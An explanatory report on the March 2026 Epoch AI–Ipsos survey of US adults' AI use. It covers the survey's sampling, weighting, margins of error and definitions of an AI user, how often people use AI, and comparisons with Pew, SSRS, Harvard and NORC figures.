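# Intensity and type of AI use in the April 2026 Epoch AI–Ipsos survey

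## The survey and how its percentages are calculated

The Epoch AI–Ipsos survey is a poll of 2,021 US adults about their use of AI services, meaning consumer-facing generative AI products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, including versions built into search engines and office software. Respondents answered online in early March 2026. They reported which services they had used in the past week, on how many days, how heavily on the day they used AI most, for what kinds of task, and who paid. Employed respondents also answered questions about AI at work. Half of the respondents were weekly AI users, meaning they had used at least one service in the past week, and most of the survey's percentages describe only that half. These percentages are easy to mistake for shares of all US adults, which makes a result look about twice as large as it is.

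Ipsos, a polling company, ran the interviews for Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization. Epoch AI's director describes its mission in *What is Epoch?* (2025) as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading. Donors fund most of Epoch AI's work. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

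### Publication and dates

Epoch AI published the first results on April 9, 2026, in *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), and NBC News covered the poll the same day. Ipsos issued a press release, *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), on April 13. The fullest record is the topline document (Ipsos, 2026), which lists every question, the group that answered it and the weighted answers.

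Sources differ on the interview dates. Epoch AI gives March 3–5, while Ipsos gives March 3–6 in its press release and on the cover of the topline. In the closing note of the April version of the topline, Ipsos wrote April 3–6, almost certainly by mistake. Epoch AI lists three waves that spring: 2,021 people on March 3–5, 2,028 on March 13–15 and 1,020 on April 3–5. This survey had 2,021 respondents, so it was the first wave, and the wrong month may have come from the third. Ipsos (2026) corrected the closing note to March 3–6 in a June version of the topline. The two organizations' dates still differ by one day, but this does not affect the results.

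### A panel recruited by post

Ipsos drew its respondents from KnowledgePanel, a standing group of about 61,000 people who have agreed to take surveys online. It is a probability panel, which means that Ipsos chooses at random whom to invite. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel® Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025), the company takes a random sample of addresses from the US Postal Service's list of residential delivery points, with extra invitations for kinds of household that rarely join, and mails each address an invitation with a dollar enclosed. Ipsos gives homes without internet access a tablet and a data plan. This matters for a survey about AI, because an online panel without such homes would leave out many of the people least likely to use AI.

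People find opt-in panels through advertisements or email lists and sign themselves up, usually for rewards, so nobody knows what chance any given American had of ending up in one. People can join KnowledgePanel only by invitation, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel*. The Ipsos memorandum cites a 2011 comparison in which opt-in panelists agreed more often than other people that they try new products before anyone else does. A sample of such people would probably overstate the use of any new technology, including AI.

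Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) reported that the average error of three opt-in samples was about twice that of three probability panels. AAPOR, the US pollsters' professional association, considers it misleading to quote a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample, as Langer (2026) noted at its annual conference in May.

The main weakness of a probability panel is that most people ignore the letter inviting them to join. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that 635,000 households were sampled for recruitment in 2025 and 20,354 new members joined, or about three members for every hundred households. In an earlier recruitment wave, in 2019, Ipsos (2021) counted 2,019 recruits from 40,000 addresses, or 5%. On average, 65% of members invited to a survey that runs for five days or more complete it. Together, these rates imply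 that two or three of every hundred people Ipsos tries to reach complete such a survey, before accounting for members who drop out of the panel. This is a rough estimate, since Ipsos gave no overall response rate in the topline, but a rate this low is ordinary for the field.

Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, put response rates for the most rigorous probability samples at about 1.6 to 3.4%. They think it very unlikely that the two or three people in a hundred who answer resemble those who don't, and they conclude that random invitation is no longer much of a guide to a survey's accuracy. They also object that the opt-in samples in Pew's comparison used crude quotas that better firms have abandoned. Both work for Verasight, which sells surveys of both kinds. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) take the other side in *Using Nonprobability Survey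 Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, but they work for NORC, which runs a probability panel, so commercial interest doesn't settle whom to believe. For measuring AI use, random invitation still seems worth having because it keeps out enthusiasts who sign themselves up, though it can't correct for the people who don't respond.

### What weighting does, and what it cannot do

Weighting corrects a sample whose make-up differs from the country's. Suppose adults under 30 are 20% of the population but only 16% of the respondents. Each respondent under 30 then counts as 1.25 people, and respondents in overrepresented groups count as slightly less than one. A weighted percentage is the sum of the weights of everyone who gave a particular answer, divided by the sum of the weights of everyone in the group.

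Ipsos weighted the March sample on gender by age, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan status, education, household income, 2024 vote and party identification. Most of the targets came from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey. The weighting made only small adjustments because Ipsos had already balanced the sample during selection. Ipsos first weights its whole panel to the census figures, then picks members for each survey with a probability proportional to those weights, so the people it invites already resemble the country's population.

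None of the weighting variables measures how people feel about technology. Suppose that among adults over 60 with a high-school education, those who join an online panel are more at ease with computers than those who decline. The sample will then overstate AI use in that group. If the group is also short of respondents, weighting it up to its proper size increases the error's effect on the overall estimate. Enns and Marshall make this argument about political interest, and it applies equally to AI use. It is hard to say whether this is happening in KnowledgePanel.

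The best available check is indirect. Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*, compared several test samples from the panel with large government surveys and found an average gap of 2.22 percentage points under the standard method. The researchers work for Ipsos. They compared topics such as housing, cars, health, military service and volunteering, so the panel could match the country on these and still misrepresent chatbot use. They also found that weighting on both 2024 vote and a five-way measure of party identification, as Ipsos did in March, may add a little bias. Any such effect is small, because the average gaps for all the methods they tried were between 2.14 and 2.40 points.

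Ipsos conducted the March poll only in English, although the panel has about 3,700 Spanish-language members. Hispanic adults who answered in English therefore stand in for those who could not, and weighting cannot correct for the missing group.

### The base

The base of a percentage is the group of respondents who answered the question. Four bases cover most of the survey.

| Base | Respondents | What they answered | Margin of error at 95%, for a result near 50% |
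|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,021 | Services used in the past week; paid subscriptions | 2.2 points |
| Weekly AI users | 1,032 | Days of use, heaviness, tasks, ways of using AI, usage limits | about 3.1 points |
| Employed weekly AI users | 719 | Work or personal use; job tasks AI has taken over or made possible | about 3.7 points |
| Employed weekly AI users who used AI for work | 373 | Whether the employer provided the AI | about 5.1 points |

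The counts are unweighted numbers of respondents, while the percentages are weighted. The group of 373 is narrower than its label suggests because it includes only people who used AI mostly for work or about equally for work and personal purposes. It excludes someone who used AI mainly at home and once or twice at the office. The March questionnaire contains no question about whether people have a job. The 719 presumably come from the profile that Ipsos keeps on each panel member, which includes employment status according to its *Panel Book* (2026).

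Weekly AI users make up 50% of adults, so halving a share of weekly users gives the share of adults. For example, 6% of weekly users used AI heavily on their busiest day, which is 3% of adults. The topline makes the two shares somewhat easy to confuse. Ipsos labels many questions with their base in square brackets, but the question about heavy use identifies its base only in the column heading above the answers, as "AI User".

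Ipsos asked about tasks with the words "have you ever", but asked only people who had used AI in the past week. The 44% of weekly users who had ever created or edited an image with AI amount to 22% of adults. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out people who, for example, made images throughout January but used no AI in the week before the interview.

The topline doesn't give the employed groups as a weighted share of adults, so their share has to be estimated from the raw counts. Employed weekly users were 719 of 2,021 respondents, or about 36%. If 26% of them used AI mostly for work, that is about 9% of adults. These counts can't be used to calculate a share of American workers, because the topline doesn't show how many of the people who had not used AI had jobs.

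Epoch AI and Ipsos sometimes calculate percentages for the same question from different groups of respondents. Ipsos reports that AI now does parts of the job for 20% of employed weekly users. Epoch AI reports 27% because it counts only those who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees them separately might mistake the difference for a change over time.

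### Margin of error and the Wilson interval

A sample of 2,021 people will differ from the country by chance. Ipsos puts the margin of sampling error for the full sample at 2.2 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If it repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95% of the samples would give a result within 2.2 points of the one it would get by surveying everyone. The margin is widest for results near 50%. It covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not errors caused by refusals, forgetfulness or badly worded questions.

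The figure includes a design effect of 1.02, which measures the precision lost by weighting respondents unequally. Dividing 2,021 by 1.02 gives an effective sample size of about 1,980, so weighting lost the equivalent of about 40 interviews. This loss is unusually small because of how the sample was selected. PPC Land reported a design effect of 1.4 for a May 2026 survey of AI use on another probability panel, which reduces 1,030 interviews to an effective sample of about 740. A low design effect is a sign of precision, but it isn't evidence that the people who answered were typical. The margins for the smaller groups in the table assume the same design effect.

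Epoch AI shows its uncertainty differently. In the March edition of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) it uses 90% Wilson score intervals, from this formula:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

Here *p* is the weighted percentage written as a fraction, *n* is the effective sample size of the base, and *z* is 1.645, the value for 90% confidence. The formula shifts the middle of the interval slightly towards 50% and keeps both ends between 0 and 100%. With the familiar "plus or minus" calculation, the lower end can fall below zero when the percentage or the group is small. Epoch AI used a calculation of this kind until August 14, 2026, so intervals copied from its site in the spring may differ slightly from the current ones.

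For the 6% of weekly users who used AI heavily, *p* = 0.06 and *n* = 1,032, so the interval is centered on 6.1% and extends 1.2 points either way, from about 4.9% to 7.3%. The effective sample size is about 20 lower, but using it would not change these figures at this precision. As a share of all adults, the interval is roughly 2.5% to 3.7%. The 6% represents about 62 people, and a dozen more or fewer heavy users in the sample would not have been surprising. Ipsos also rounds to whole numbers, so its 6% could be anything from 5.5% to 6.5%.

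Epoch AI's intervals use 90% confidence and Ipsos's margins of error use 95%, so the two can't be compared directly. At 90% confidence, Ipsos's margin of 2.2 points for the full sample would be 1.8 points. At 95%, Epoch AI's interval for heavy users would widen to between 4.7% and 7.6%.

### The fictitious service

Epoch AI and Ipsos included a fictitious product, "Clarity AI", in the questionnaire to catch respondents who click without reading or who claim things that aren't true. Fewer than 0.5% of respondents said they had used it in the past week. In a later question, 25 people said they had a paid subscription to it.

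Epoch AI removed everyone who claimed to use Clarity AI or subscribe to it, which was also 25 people, so everyone who claimed to use it must also have claimed a subscription. Ipsos kept them in the topline, where the bases still add up to the full 2,021. This probably explains the small differences between Epoch AI's percentages and the topline's.

Twenty-five people in 2,021 is 1.2%, which is low. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents a similar trap question, and 6% said they used an invented social media platform. With three more trap questions added, including one about visits to the International Space Station, 18% failed at least one. Some of the 25 may also have been honestly mistaken, because most of the subscription claims were for one that an employer or school supplied, and many people don't know what software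 their employer pays for.

A single invented name will miss some careless respondents too. In Mercer's study, 12% of the answers to an open question were gibberish, irrelevant or otherwise suspect, and removing everyone who had failed a trap lowered the share only to 7%.

The 25 respondents who said yes to a product that doesn't exist have very little effect on large percentages but could change small ones substantially. If all 25 were weekly users, removing them would cut the base from 1,032 to 1,007. An answer that half the users gave could then move by at most 1.2 points. An answer that 6% gave could drop to 3.7% if all 25 had chosen it, or rise to 6.2% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but people who say yes to a nonexistent product will tend to say yes to other rare things, which may inflate the 9% of weekly users who reported having used an AI agent.

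The treatment of people who picked the fictitious service had changed by the October 2026 wave. Ipsos was by then removing them before it delivered the data, according to the October edition of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

### What people can and will report

All of the survey's figures rely on respondents' own accounts, with no records of actual use to check them against. Epoch AI warns of "recall error or misclassification" in its notes on the data. Respondents may underreport their use by forgetting a single question they asked a chatbot a few days earlier, or overreport it by counting use from nine days ago as within the past week. The question about heaviness of use relies even more on memory, because respondents must work out which day they used AI most before describing it.

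Respondents could also interpret the wording differently. Ipsos defined the heaviest level of use as using AI "repeatedly" or relying on it "heavily throughout the day". A programmer who sends forty prompts before lunch and a student who spends an hour on one essay might both choose that answer, or neither might, depending on what each considers normal.

Some people may hide their AI use. A worker whose employer forbids chatbots has a reason to deny using one, and so does a student who handed in a chatbot's essay. According to the Ipsos memorandum, people distort their answers less when they fill in a form alone than when an interviewer is listening. That helps here, but it doesn't remove the motive. Others may exaggerate their use to seem up to date. The survey doesn't show which tendency is stronger.

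Epoch AI made some of the survey's wording more precise for October. It asked about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", told respondents at the start what an AI service is, and defined what counts as work. It cautions that the new wording may change how people report their use, so part of any difference between March and October may come from the questions.

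## Who counts as an AI user

The March survey opens with the question "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" Ipsos listed nine real products, the fictitious Clarity AI and "Other" as options. Anyone who chose at least one of them counts as a weekly AI user. ChatGPT came first with 31% of adults, followed by Google Gemini (21%), Microsoft Copilot (11%), Meta AI (8%), Grok (5%), Claude (3%) and Perplexity (2%). Character.AI and DeepSeek had 1% each, and 2% of adults chose "Other". Of all adults, 49% had used no AI service and 1% skipped the question.

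The shares of adults who had used each service add up to 85%, but only 50% had used any, so the average weekly user had used about 1.7 services. ChatGPT users make up 62% of weekly users. The other 38% qualified through a different service, in most cases one built into a product they may already have had, such as Google Search, Word or WhatsApp. Whether these people count as AI users depends on the meaning of "used", which Ipsos did not define.

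### AI inside other products

Epoch AI anticipated part of this problem. People who chose Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok or Perplexity got a follow-up question about how they had reached the service, and they could give more than one answer. Epoch AI describes this as a validation question.

| How respondents reached the service | Gemini (264 people) | Copilot (184) | Meta AI (132) |
|---|---|---|---|
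| Typed a question on its own website or app | 39% | 42% | 21% |
| Saw an AI summary or answer while searching | 47% | 23% | 40% |
| Used a feature built into another product | 32% | 61% | 55% |
| Not sure | 5% | 3% | 8% |

For Copilot, the other products are Microsoft apps such as Word, Excel and Teams. For Meta AI, they are WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. Ipsos published no breakdown for Grok or Perplexity because fewer than 100 people answered for each.

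These answers change the gaps between services more than their order. If the 39% holds for all Gemini users, about 8% of adults typed a question on Gemini's own site or app that week. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini as a stand-alone chatbot would then be closer to 31% versus 8% than to 31% versus 21%.

If 21% of 2,021 people used Gemini, about 420 should have answered its follow-up, but only 264 did. The shortfall is smaller for Copilot and Meta AI, and Perplexity has none. Ipsos may have asked each person about only one of these services and given priority to the less used ones, which would produce this pattern, but neither Ipsos nor Epoch AI has published an explanation. If Ipsos did this, the Gemini column describes people who used none of the other four, and they may be more casual users than the rest.

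Epoch AI excluded only the people who said they had used the fictitious service, and did not remove anyone based on the follow-up. Someone whose only contact with AI was a summary above search results therefore stayed in the group, and answered how many days they had used AI and how heavily.

### Whether reading a summary is use

Most embedded AI is fairly easy to count as use. Asking Copilot to shorten a paragraph in Word is the same request as asking ChatGPT to shorten it. Search summaries are harder to classify because the reader may not have asked for one. Ipsos reflected this difference in its answer options, in which respondents "saw" a summary but "used" a built-in feature.

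A study of how many people AI reaches should include people who read Google's AI summaries, because they get text that a generative model wrote in answer to their question and may act on it without opening a website. The case against counting them seems stronger when measuring how intensively people use AI, since a question about how many tasks someone used AI for assumes that they turned to it for a task. These readers typed the same kind of search they would have typed in 2020, and Google decided whether a summary appeared. Google could add millions of "users" by showing summaries more often, even if nobody changed their habits.

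The topline doesn't show how many weekly users had used AI only through the summary. In the Gemini group, between 21% and 47% had used Gemini only that way. The lower bound follows from the fact that at most 79% gave any other answer. Combining the maximums for Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI gives about 16% of adults, or three in ten weekly users. That ceiling is far too high, because it assumes that none of these people also used ChatGPT or typed a question to a second service.

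A later question gives a rough check on how many weekly users were only reading summaries. It asked which ways people had ever interacted with an AI service, and 75% of weekly users said they had typed a question or prompt. The other quarter includes people who talk to AI aloud or use it inside an app, and only 4% of weekly users had done none of the seven things listed. But someone who typed a prompt in January may have seen only summaries in the survey week. A plausible guess is that between 5% and 25% of weekly users were only reading summaries. Epoch AI publishes individual responses, so a closer count may be possible.

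### The readers who said they used no AI

The follow-up question could catch people who overstated their AI use but not those who understated it, because anyone who read a Google summary without thinking of it as Gemini was never asked the question. The second group is probably much larger.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults on February 17–23 whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results. Sixty percent said yes, 30% said no, and 10% were not sure. In the Epoch AI–Ipsos survey two weeks later, only about 10% of adults reported a Gemini summary (47% of 21%). Part of the gap arises because Pew asked about "ever" and Ipsos about one week. Pew also covered every search engine. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, since five in six readers of AI summaries would have to have seen none from Google in a given week. Most of them probably didn't connect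 the summary with the name Gemini, or didn't think of reading it as using AI. Two people who read the same summary could therefore be classified differently, one as an AI user and the other as a non-user.

Counting everyone who reads AI search summaries as an AI user would also make the group older. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 72% of adults under 30 read them, compared with 38% of those 65 and over. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that roughly three-quarters of this older group never use a chatbot, so about 50% more of them read summaries than use chatbots.

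Of the March weekly users, 62% reported light use, meaning one or two quick tasks on their busiest day, 32% moderate use and 6% heavy use. The table shows how these shares would change if some people who only read summaries left the group or others joined it, assuming that all of them would report light use.

| Who counts as a user | Users as a share of adults | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
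| Without summary-only readers, if they are a quarter of users | 38% | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| Without them, if they are a tenth | 45% | 58% | 36% | 7% |
| As published | 50% | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| With extra readers equal to 10% of adults | 60% | 68% | 27% | 5% |
| With extra readers equal to 30% of adults | 80% | 76% | 20% | 4% |

The last two rows use Pew's 60%. If every weekly user of AI services reads summaries, then 10% of adults read summaries but aren't weekly users. That group is 30% of adults if reading summaries is unrelated to using AI services. The true share is probably in between, and lower for a single week.

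The share of users who are light users therefore ranges from about half to three-quarters, depending only on who counts as a user. The share of *adults* who are heavy users is 3% in every row, because adding or removing light users doesn't change the number of heavy users. So a share of all adults is usually the safer figure to quote.

### How other surveys define a user

Several other polls published in 2026 also found that about half of Americans or somewhat more use AI, but their results are less similar than they appear because their questions covered different things.

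Pew asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", with no time limit. Edison Research at SSRS (2026), the audience-research arm of a polling company, asks about use of named AI platforms in the past week. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* covers adults aged 18 to 64 and reports any use, use in the last week and daily use separately, with any use as its headline figure. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), a working paper by the economists who run the tracker, gives the wording of their 2024 surveys. The economists defined generative AI as creating text, images, audio or video "in response to prompts", then asked whether people used it for their job and, separately, outside it.

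| Survey | What counts | Period | Population | Date in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Epoch AI | Using any listed AI service | Past week | Adults | March 3–5 | 50% |
| Pew Research Center | Using a chatbot | Ever | Adults | February 17–23 | 49% |
| Pew Research Center | Reading AI search summaries | Ever | Adults | February 17–23 | 60% |
| Edison Research at SSRS | Using any listed AI platform | Past week | Adults | February 5–9 | 52% |
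| Edison Research at SSRS | The same, with Meta AI on the list | Past week | Adults | May 14–18 | 65% |
| Harvard University | Using generative AI, at work or elsewhere | No limit | Adults aged 18–64 | August | 60.8% |

Pew's 49% is close to Ipsos' 50%, but it includes people who use a chatbot once a month. In Pew's survey, 34% of adults used one at least several times a week and 15% less often, so weekly chatbot users make up between 34% and 49% of adults, below the Ipsos figure. Embedded AI could account for the difference, as could the list of products, which may remind people of products they had forgotten using.

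Some people may have reported search summaries as Gemini use to Ipsos but not to Pew, which had asked about chatbots. In the March Ipsos survey, 31% reported using ChatGPT, compared with 44% who told Pew they ever use it, a ratio of about 70%. The ratio for Gemini is higher, at 88% (21% against 24%). This is weak evidence, because Copilot and Meta AI also come inside other products but have lower ratios than ChatGPT.

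The tracker's 60.8% would be several points lower if it included people over 64, who use AI least, and lower still if it counted only people who had used AI in the past week. In 2024, Bick and colleagues found that 39.6% of respondents used generative AI, but 7.3 percentage points of that came from people who had not used it in the previous week. If the same share of users had not used it in the previous week in August 2026, about 50% of working-age adults would have been weekly users.

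### Wording changes and real growth

In SSRS' panel, the share of adults counted as AI users rose from 52% to 65% in just over three months. With about 1,000 people in each wave, chance could explain a difference of about 5 points, not 13, but a change in the list of platforms may explain part of the rise. SSRS added Meta AI on March 10, according to PPC Land, and by May, 14% of adults reported using it. People who used only Meta AI could not have counted as users in February.

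They can't be the whole explanation. Over the same months ChatGPT rose from 36% to 43%, Gemini from 25% to 38% and Claude from 4% to 9%, and all three were on the list throughout. The rise in ChatGPT is the best evidence of real growth, since few people encounter it without seeking it out. Gemini's rise is harder to interpret because, as PPC Land points out, a person who opens Gemini once from a Google search result may report weekly use.

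Epoch AI repeated its question with identical wording in its two later spring waves, the last of them a month after the first. Claude went from 3.0% of adults to 4.4% and then 4.3%, and no other service showed a statistically significant rise. Claude's rise was only narrowly significant, and Epoch AI notes that it would not be significant after a correction for testing ten services at once. These results are compatible with SSRS' finding on ChatGPT, because at SSRS' pace ChatGPT would have gained about 2 points in that month, too little for samples of this size to detect reliably. Gemini would have gained about 4 points, which the survey would probably have detected. Either Gemini's growth came mostly outside that month, or something other than use contributed to SSRS' figure.

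Pew's series has a different break, between August 2024, when 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot, and 2026, when 49% said they ever use one. In 2024, Pew asked about use only if people had heard of chatbots, which excluded the 28% who had heard nothing about them. Bick and colleagues tested the effect of such a filter in August 2025 by randomly assigning respondents to one of two versions of their survey, as they explain in a later online appendix to their paper. One group was first asked whether they had heard of generative AI, and 79.6% said they had. The other group was asked directly about use, with "had not heard of it" among the reasons for not using it, and 88.4% of that group had heard of it. Among people who had heard of it, use was about equally common in both groups, so the filter lowered reported use overall. Some respondents may have said they had not heard of it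 to get a shorter survey.

The researchers raised their 2024 estimates by 5 to 6 points to correct for this. If Pew's filter had a similar effect, it would account for about a third of the 16-point rise. The change from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use" should have lowered Pew's figure, since it drops people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. Most of Pew's increase therefore looks real.

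Differences between samples can be larger than any of these effects. In Epoch AI's first poll, which Blue Rose Research ran in November and December 2025, 3,382 of 5,660 respondents had used an AI service in the past week, or 60% before weighting (Epoch AI weighted the published results to registered voters). The wording was narrower than in March; the questionnaire, Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, describes Meta AI as "the chatbot you can talk to". Taken at face value, the two polls would mean AI use fell by ten points over the winter, which no other survey supports.

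### Household income

Epoch AI pooled its three March and April waves to compare the household incomes of each service's weekly users. About half of US adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. Among Claude users the share was 80%, with a 90% interval of 75% to 84%, although only 201 people in the pooled sample used Claude. The share was 64% for Copilot, 60% for ChatGPT, and 56% for both Grok and Gemini. Only Meta AI, at 37%, was below the national figure.

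The $100,000 line splits adults roughly in half, so the ratio between these shares is close to the ratio between rates of use. Adults above the line were about four times as likely to use Claude as adults below it, one and a half times as likely to use ChatGPT, and a little over half as likely to use Meta AI. The figures are for household income, so a low-paid worker with a well-paid spouse counts as high-income.

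Only 21% of the Meta AI users who answered the follow-up had typed a question on Meta AI's own site or app. Counting only people who open a stand-alone chatbot as AI users would therefore probably exclude more people from poorer households than from richer ones.

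## How many days a week people use AI

Weekly AI users may have used AI on anywhere from one to seven days, so Ipsos asked all 1,032 of them in the March survey, "In the last week, about how many days did you use an AI service?" Weekly users are about half of all adults, so each answer's share of all adults is about half its share of weekly users.

| Days of use in the last week | Share of weekly AI users | Share of all adults |
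|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 17% |
| Two to five | 49% | about 25% |
| Six or seven | 16% | 8% |

The bottom row shows near-daily users, about 165 people in the sample. Epoch AI's formula gives a 90% interval of 14% to 18% for their share of weekly users, or about 7% to 9% of adults.

About two-thirds of AI users used AI on two or more days, which fits Ipsos's statement in its press release that they "engage with these tools multiple times per week". The other third used it on only one day, and there were twice as many of them as near-daily users.

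Respondents chose ranges of days, so the average can only be estimated within bounds. Weekly users used AI on an average of 2.3 days if everyone was at the bottom of their range, and just under four if everyone was at the top. This means that between 16% and 28% of American adults used AI on an average day that week.

### What a count of days measures

The number of days a week people use AI is a good measure of whether it has become a habit, but not of how much they rely on it. Days are also easier to remember than minutes or prompts. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question every evening uses AI seven days a week, as does a programmer who works with Claude from morning to night, including weekends. A lawyer who spends all of Monday and Tuesday checking contracts with AI uses it two days a week, and so ranks below the person who asks one question each evening.

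Harvard University's tracker measures hours of use rather than days. By its estimate, generative AI was used in 5.3% of all work hours in August 2026. Since 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, that comes to about 13% of those workers' hours, or about five hours in a forty-hour week, if they work as long as everyone else. The estimate doesn't show whether they used it on one day a week or every day.

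Ipsos drew the line for near-daily use between five and six days, so someone who uses AI at work from Monday to Friday and never at the weekend is in the same group as someone who asked two questions all week. There could be many such people. Gallup found in February that 13% of employees used AI daily at work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). About 59% of adults have a job, so those employees are nearly 8% of adults, as many as all the near-daily users in the March survey. Some of them also use AI at weekends, but those who don't are missing from the near-daily figure, although most people would call them daily users.

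### The rise from March to August

Epoch AI reported in October that near-daily AI use had grown quickly since the first survey. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* put it at 19% of adults in August 2026, up from 8% in March.

The 19% dated to August probably comes from a poll of 1,747 people that Ipsos conducted on July 10–19 and published on August 6 as an "August 2026 poll" (Ipsos, 2026). When Epoch AI later changed its scale for days of use, it named the March and July polls as the ones that differed, which suggests that the July poll still used the old scale. A separate August poll is also possible, since Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* mentions further polls with Ipsos in June and September. If the interviews took place in July, the rise took a little over four months.

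The margin of error hardly depends on which poll the 19% came from. With 1,747 respondents, the 90% interval runs from about 17.5% to 20.6%, if weighting reduces precision as little as it did in March. With only 1,000 respondents, it would run from 17% to 21%. Both intervals are well above the 7% to 9% interval for March, so chance can't explain the increase. Near-daily use grew an estimated 2.4-fold, with a 90% interval from about 2 to 2.8, so the data only narrowly support saying that it "more than doubled".

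Americans' total use of AI did not necessarily double as well. A person who goes from five days a week to six becomes a near-daily user but uses AI on only a fifth more days. If all of the additional near-daily users, 11% of adults, made exactly this change and nobody else changed, the total number of days on which Americans used AI could have risen by as little as 6%. If the same 11% had instead gone from no use to seven days a week, the total would have risen by at least 39%. The actual increase is probably somewhere between these two cases, but the near-daily figures alone aren't enough to determine it.

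### More users or more frequent use

Near-daily use, meaning use on six or seven days a week, can grow because more people use AI or because existing users use it on more days. In March, 50% of adults were weekly users and 16% of those weekly users were near-daily users, which works out to 8% of all adults.

Growth in the number of users can't fully explain the 19%. If weekly users had kept their March habits, 119% of adults would have had to be weekly users by August to reach that figure. A larger share of weekly users must therefore have used AI nearly every day in August than in March.

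How much larger depends on the number of weekly users in August. The table shows what follows from several possible values.

| Weekly users in August, as a share of adults | Growth in users since March | Near-daily share of weekly users | Growth in that share since March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 38% | 2.4-fold |
| 65% | 1.3-fold | 29% | 1.8-fold |
| 75% | 1.5-fold | 25% | 1.6-fold |
| 100% | 2-fold | 19% | 1.2-fold |

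The second row is a reasonable guess, since Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) put weekly use at 65% in May. That figure comes from another panel, and adding Meta AI to the list of platforms raised it somewhat, but the number of users may have grown further between May and August. More frequent use contributes more in the second and third rows.

The table may understate how much habits changed among people who were already using AI in March. New users probably use it only occasionally at first, which lowers the share of all users who use it nearly every day. The main source of new near-daily users was probably the quarter of adults who had used AI on two to five days. If the whole increase came from them, a little under half of that group moved up to near-daily use. Epoch AI can't check this directly because it surveys a new sample in each wave.

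### Why Pew's daily figure is three times as high

Other surveys had found much more daily use even before March. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of adults were daily users as of February 17–23, two weeks before the Epoch AI–Ipsos survey found 8%. The 24% includes 4% who use chatbots "almost constantly", 12% who use them several times a day and 8% who use them about once a day.

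Both figures are shares of all adults, so the base doesn't explain the gap. The difference is no smaller among users alone. In Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of chatbot users were daily users, while 16% of Ipsos's weekly users in March were near-daily users. Pew also counted people who use a chatbot once a month as users, which should have lowered its daily share. Ipsos included AI built into search engines and office software, while Pew asked only about chatbots, which should have made Ipsos's figure higher. Ipsos's threshold of six days a week should also have been easier to reach than Pew's seven.

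Differences between the samples could explain a few points of the 16-point gap. They probably don't explain all of it, because both organizations recruit their panels at random by mail and the two surveys found similar numbers of users.

The remaining difference is the wording of the questions. Pew asked "About how often do you use" a chatbot, which invites people to describe their usual habit, while Ipsos asked about one particular week. A person who thinks of themselves as a daily user may well have skipped two days of that week because they were ill, were traveling, or had nothing to ask.

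The answer options probably matter even more. Pew had no option between "several times a week" and "about once a day". Someone who uses a chatbot every working day would probably choose "about once a day", or "several times a day" if they use it heavily. In the March survey, the same person falls in the "2-5 days" group. If that group was spread evenly over its four possible answers, about 6% of adults used AI on exactly five days and another 6% on four. Counting the five-day users as near-daily users would raise the near-daily share from 8% to 14% of adults, and counting the four-day users too would raise it to 20%. This rough calculation suggests that the scale could account for between a third and three-quarters of the gap. Some of the rest may come from respondents who weren't sure and picked the middle of the scale, which was "about once a day" for Pew and "2-5 days" for Ipsos.

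Another question in the same Pew survey shows how much wording can affect the result. When asked "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?", 51% of adults answered at least about once a day, more than twice the share who used a chatbot that often. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 41% already gave that answer. Very few of those people can have had a chatbot in mind. They were presumably thinking of things like voice assistants and recommended videos.

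For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how often they used AI "for personal activities" in everyday life, and 21% were daily users. Two "how often" questions on different panels therefore gave results above 20%, while a question about the number of days on a third panel gave 8%. This suggests that the wording explains the gap but doesn't prove it, because the panels also differ. A proper test would put each question to a random half of the same sample.

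| Survey | Question | Date | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | How often they use AI for personal activities: daily | November 2025 | 21% |
| Pew Research Center | How often they use a chatbot: about once a day or more | February 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | How often they interact with AI: about once a day or more | February 2026 | 51% |
| Ipsos for Epoch AI | Days of use last week: six or seven | March 2026 | 8% |
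| Edelman | Use on at least six days a week | August 2026 | 19% |

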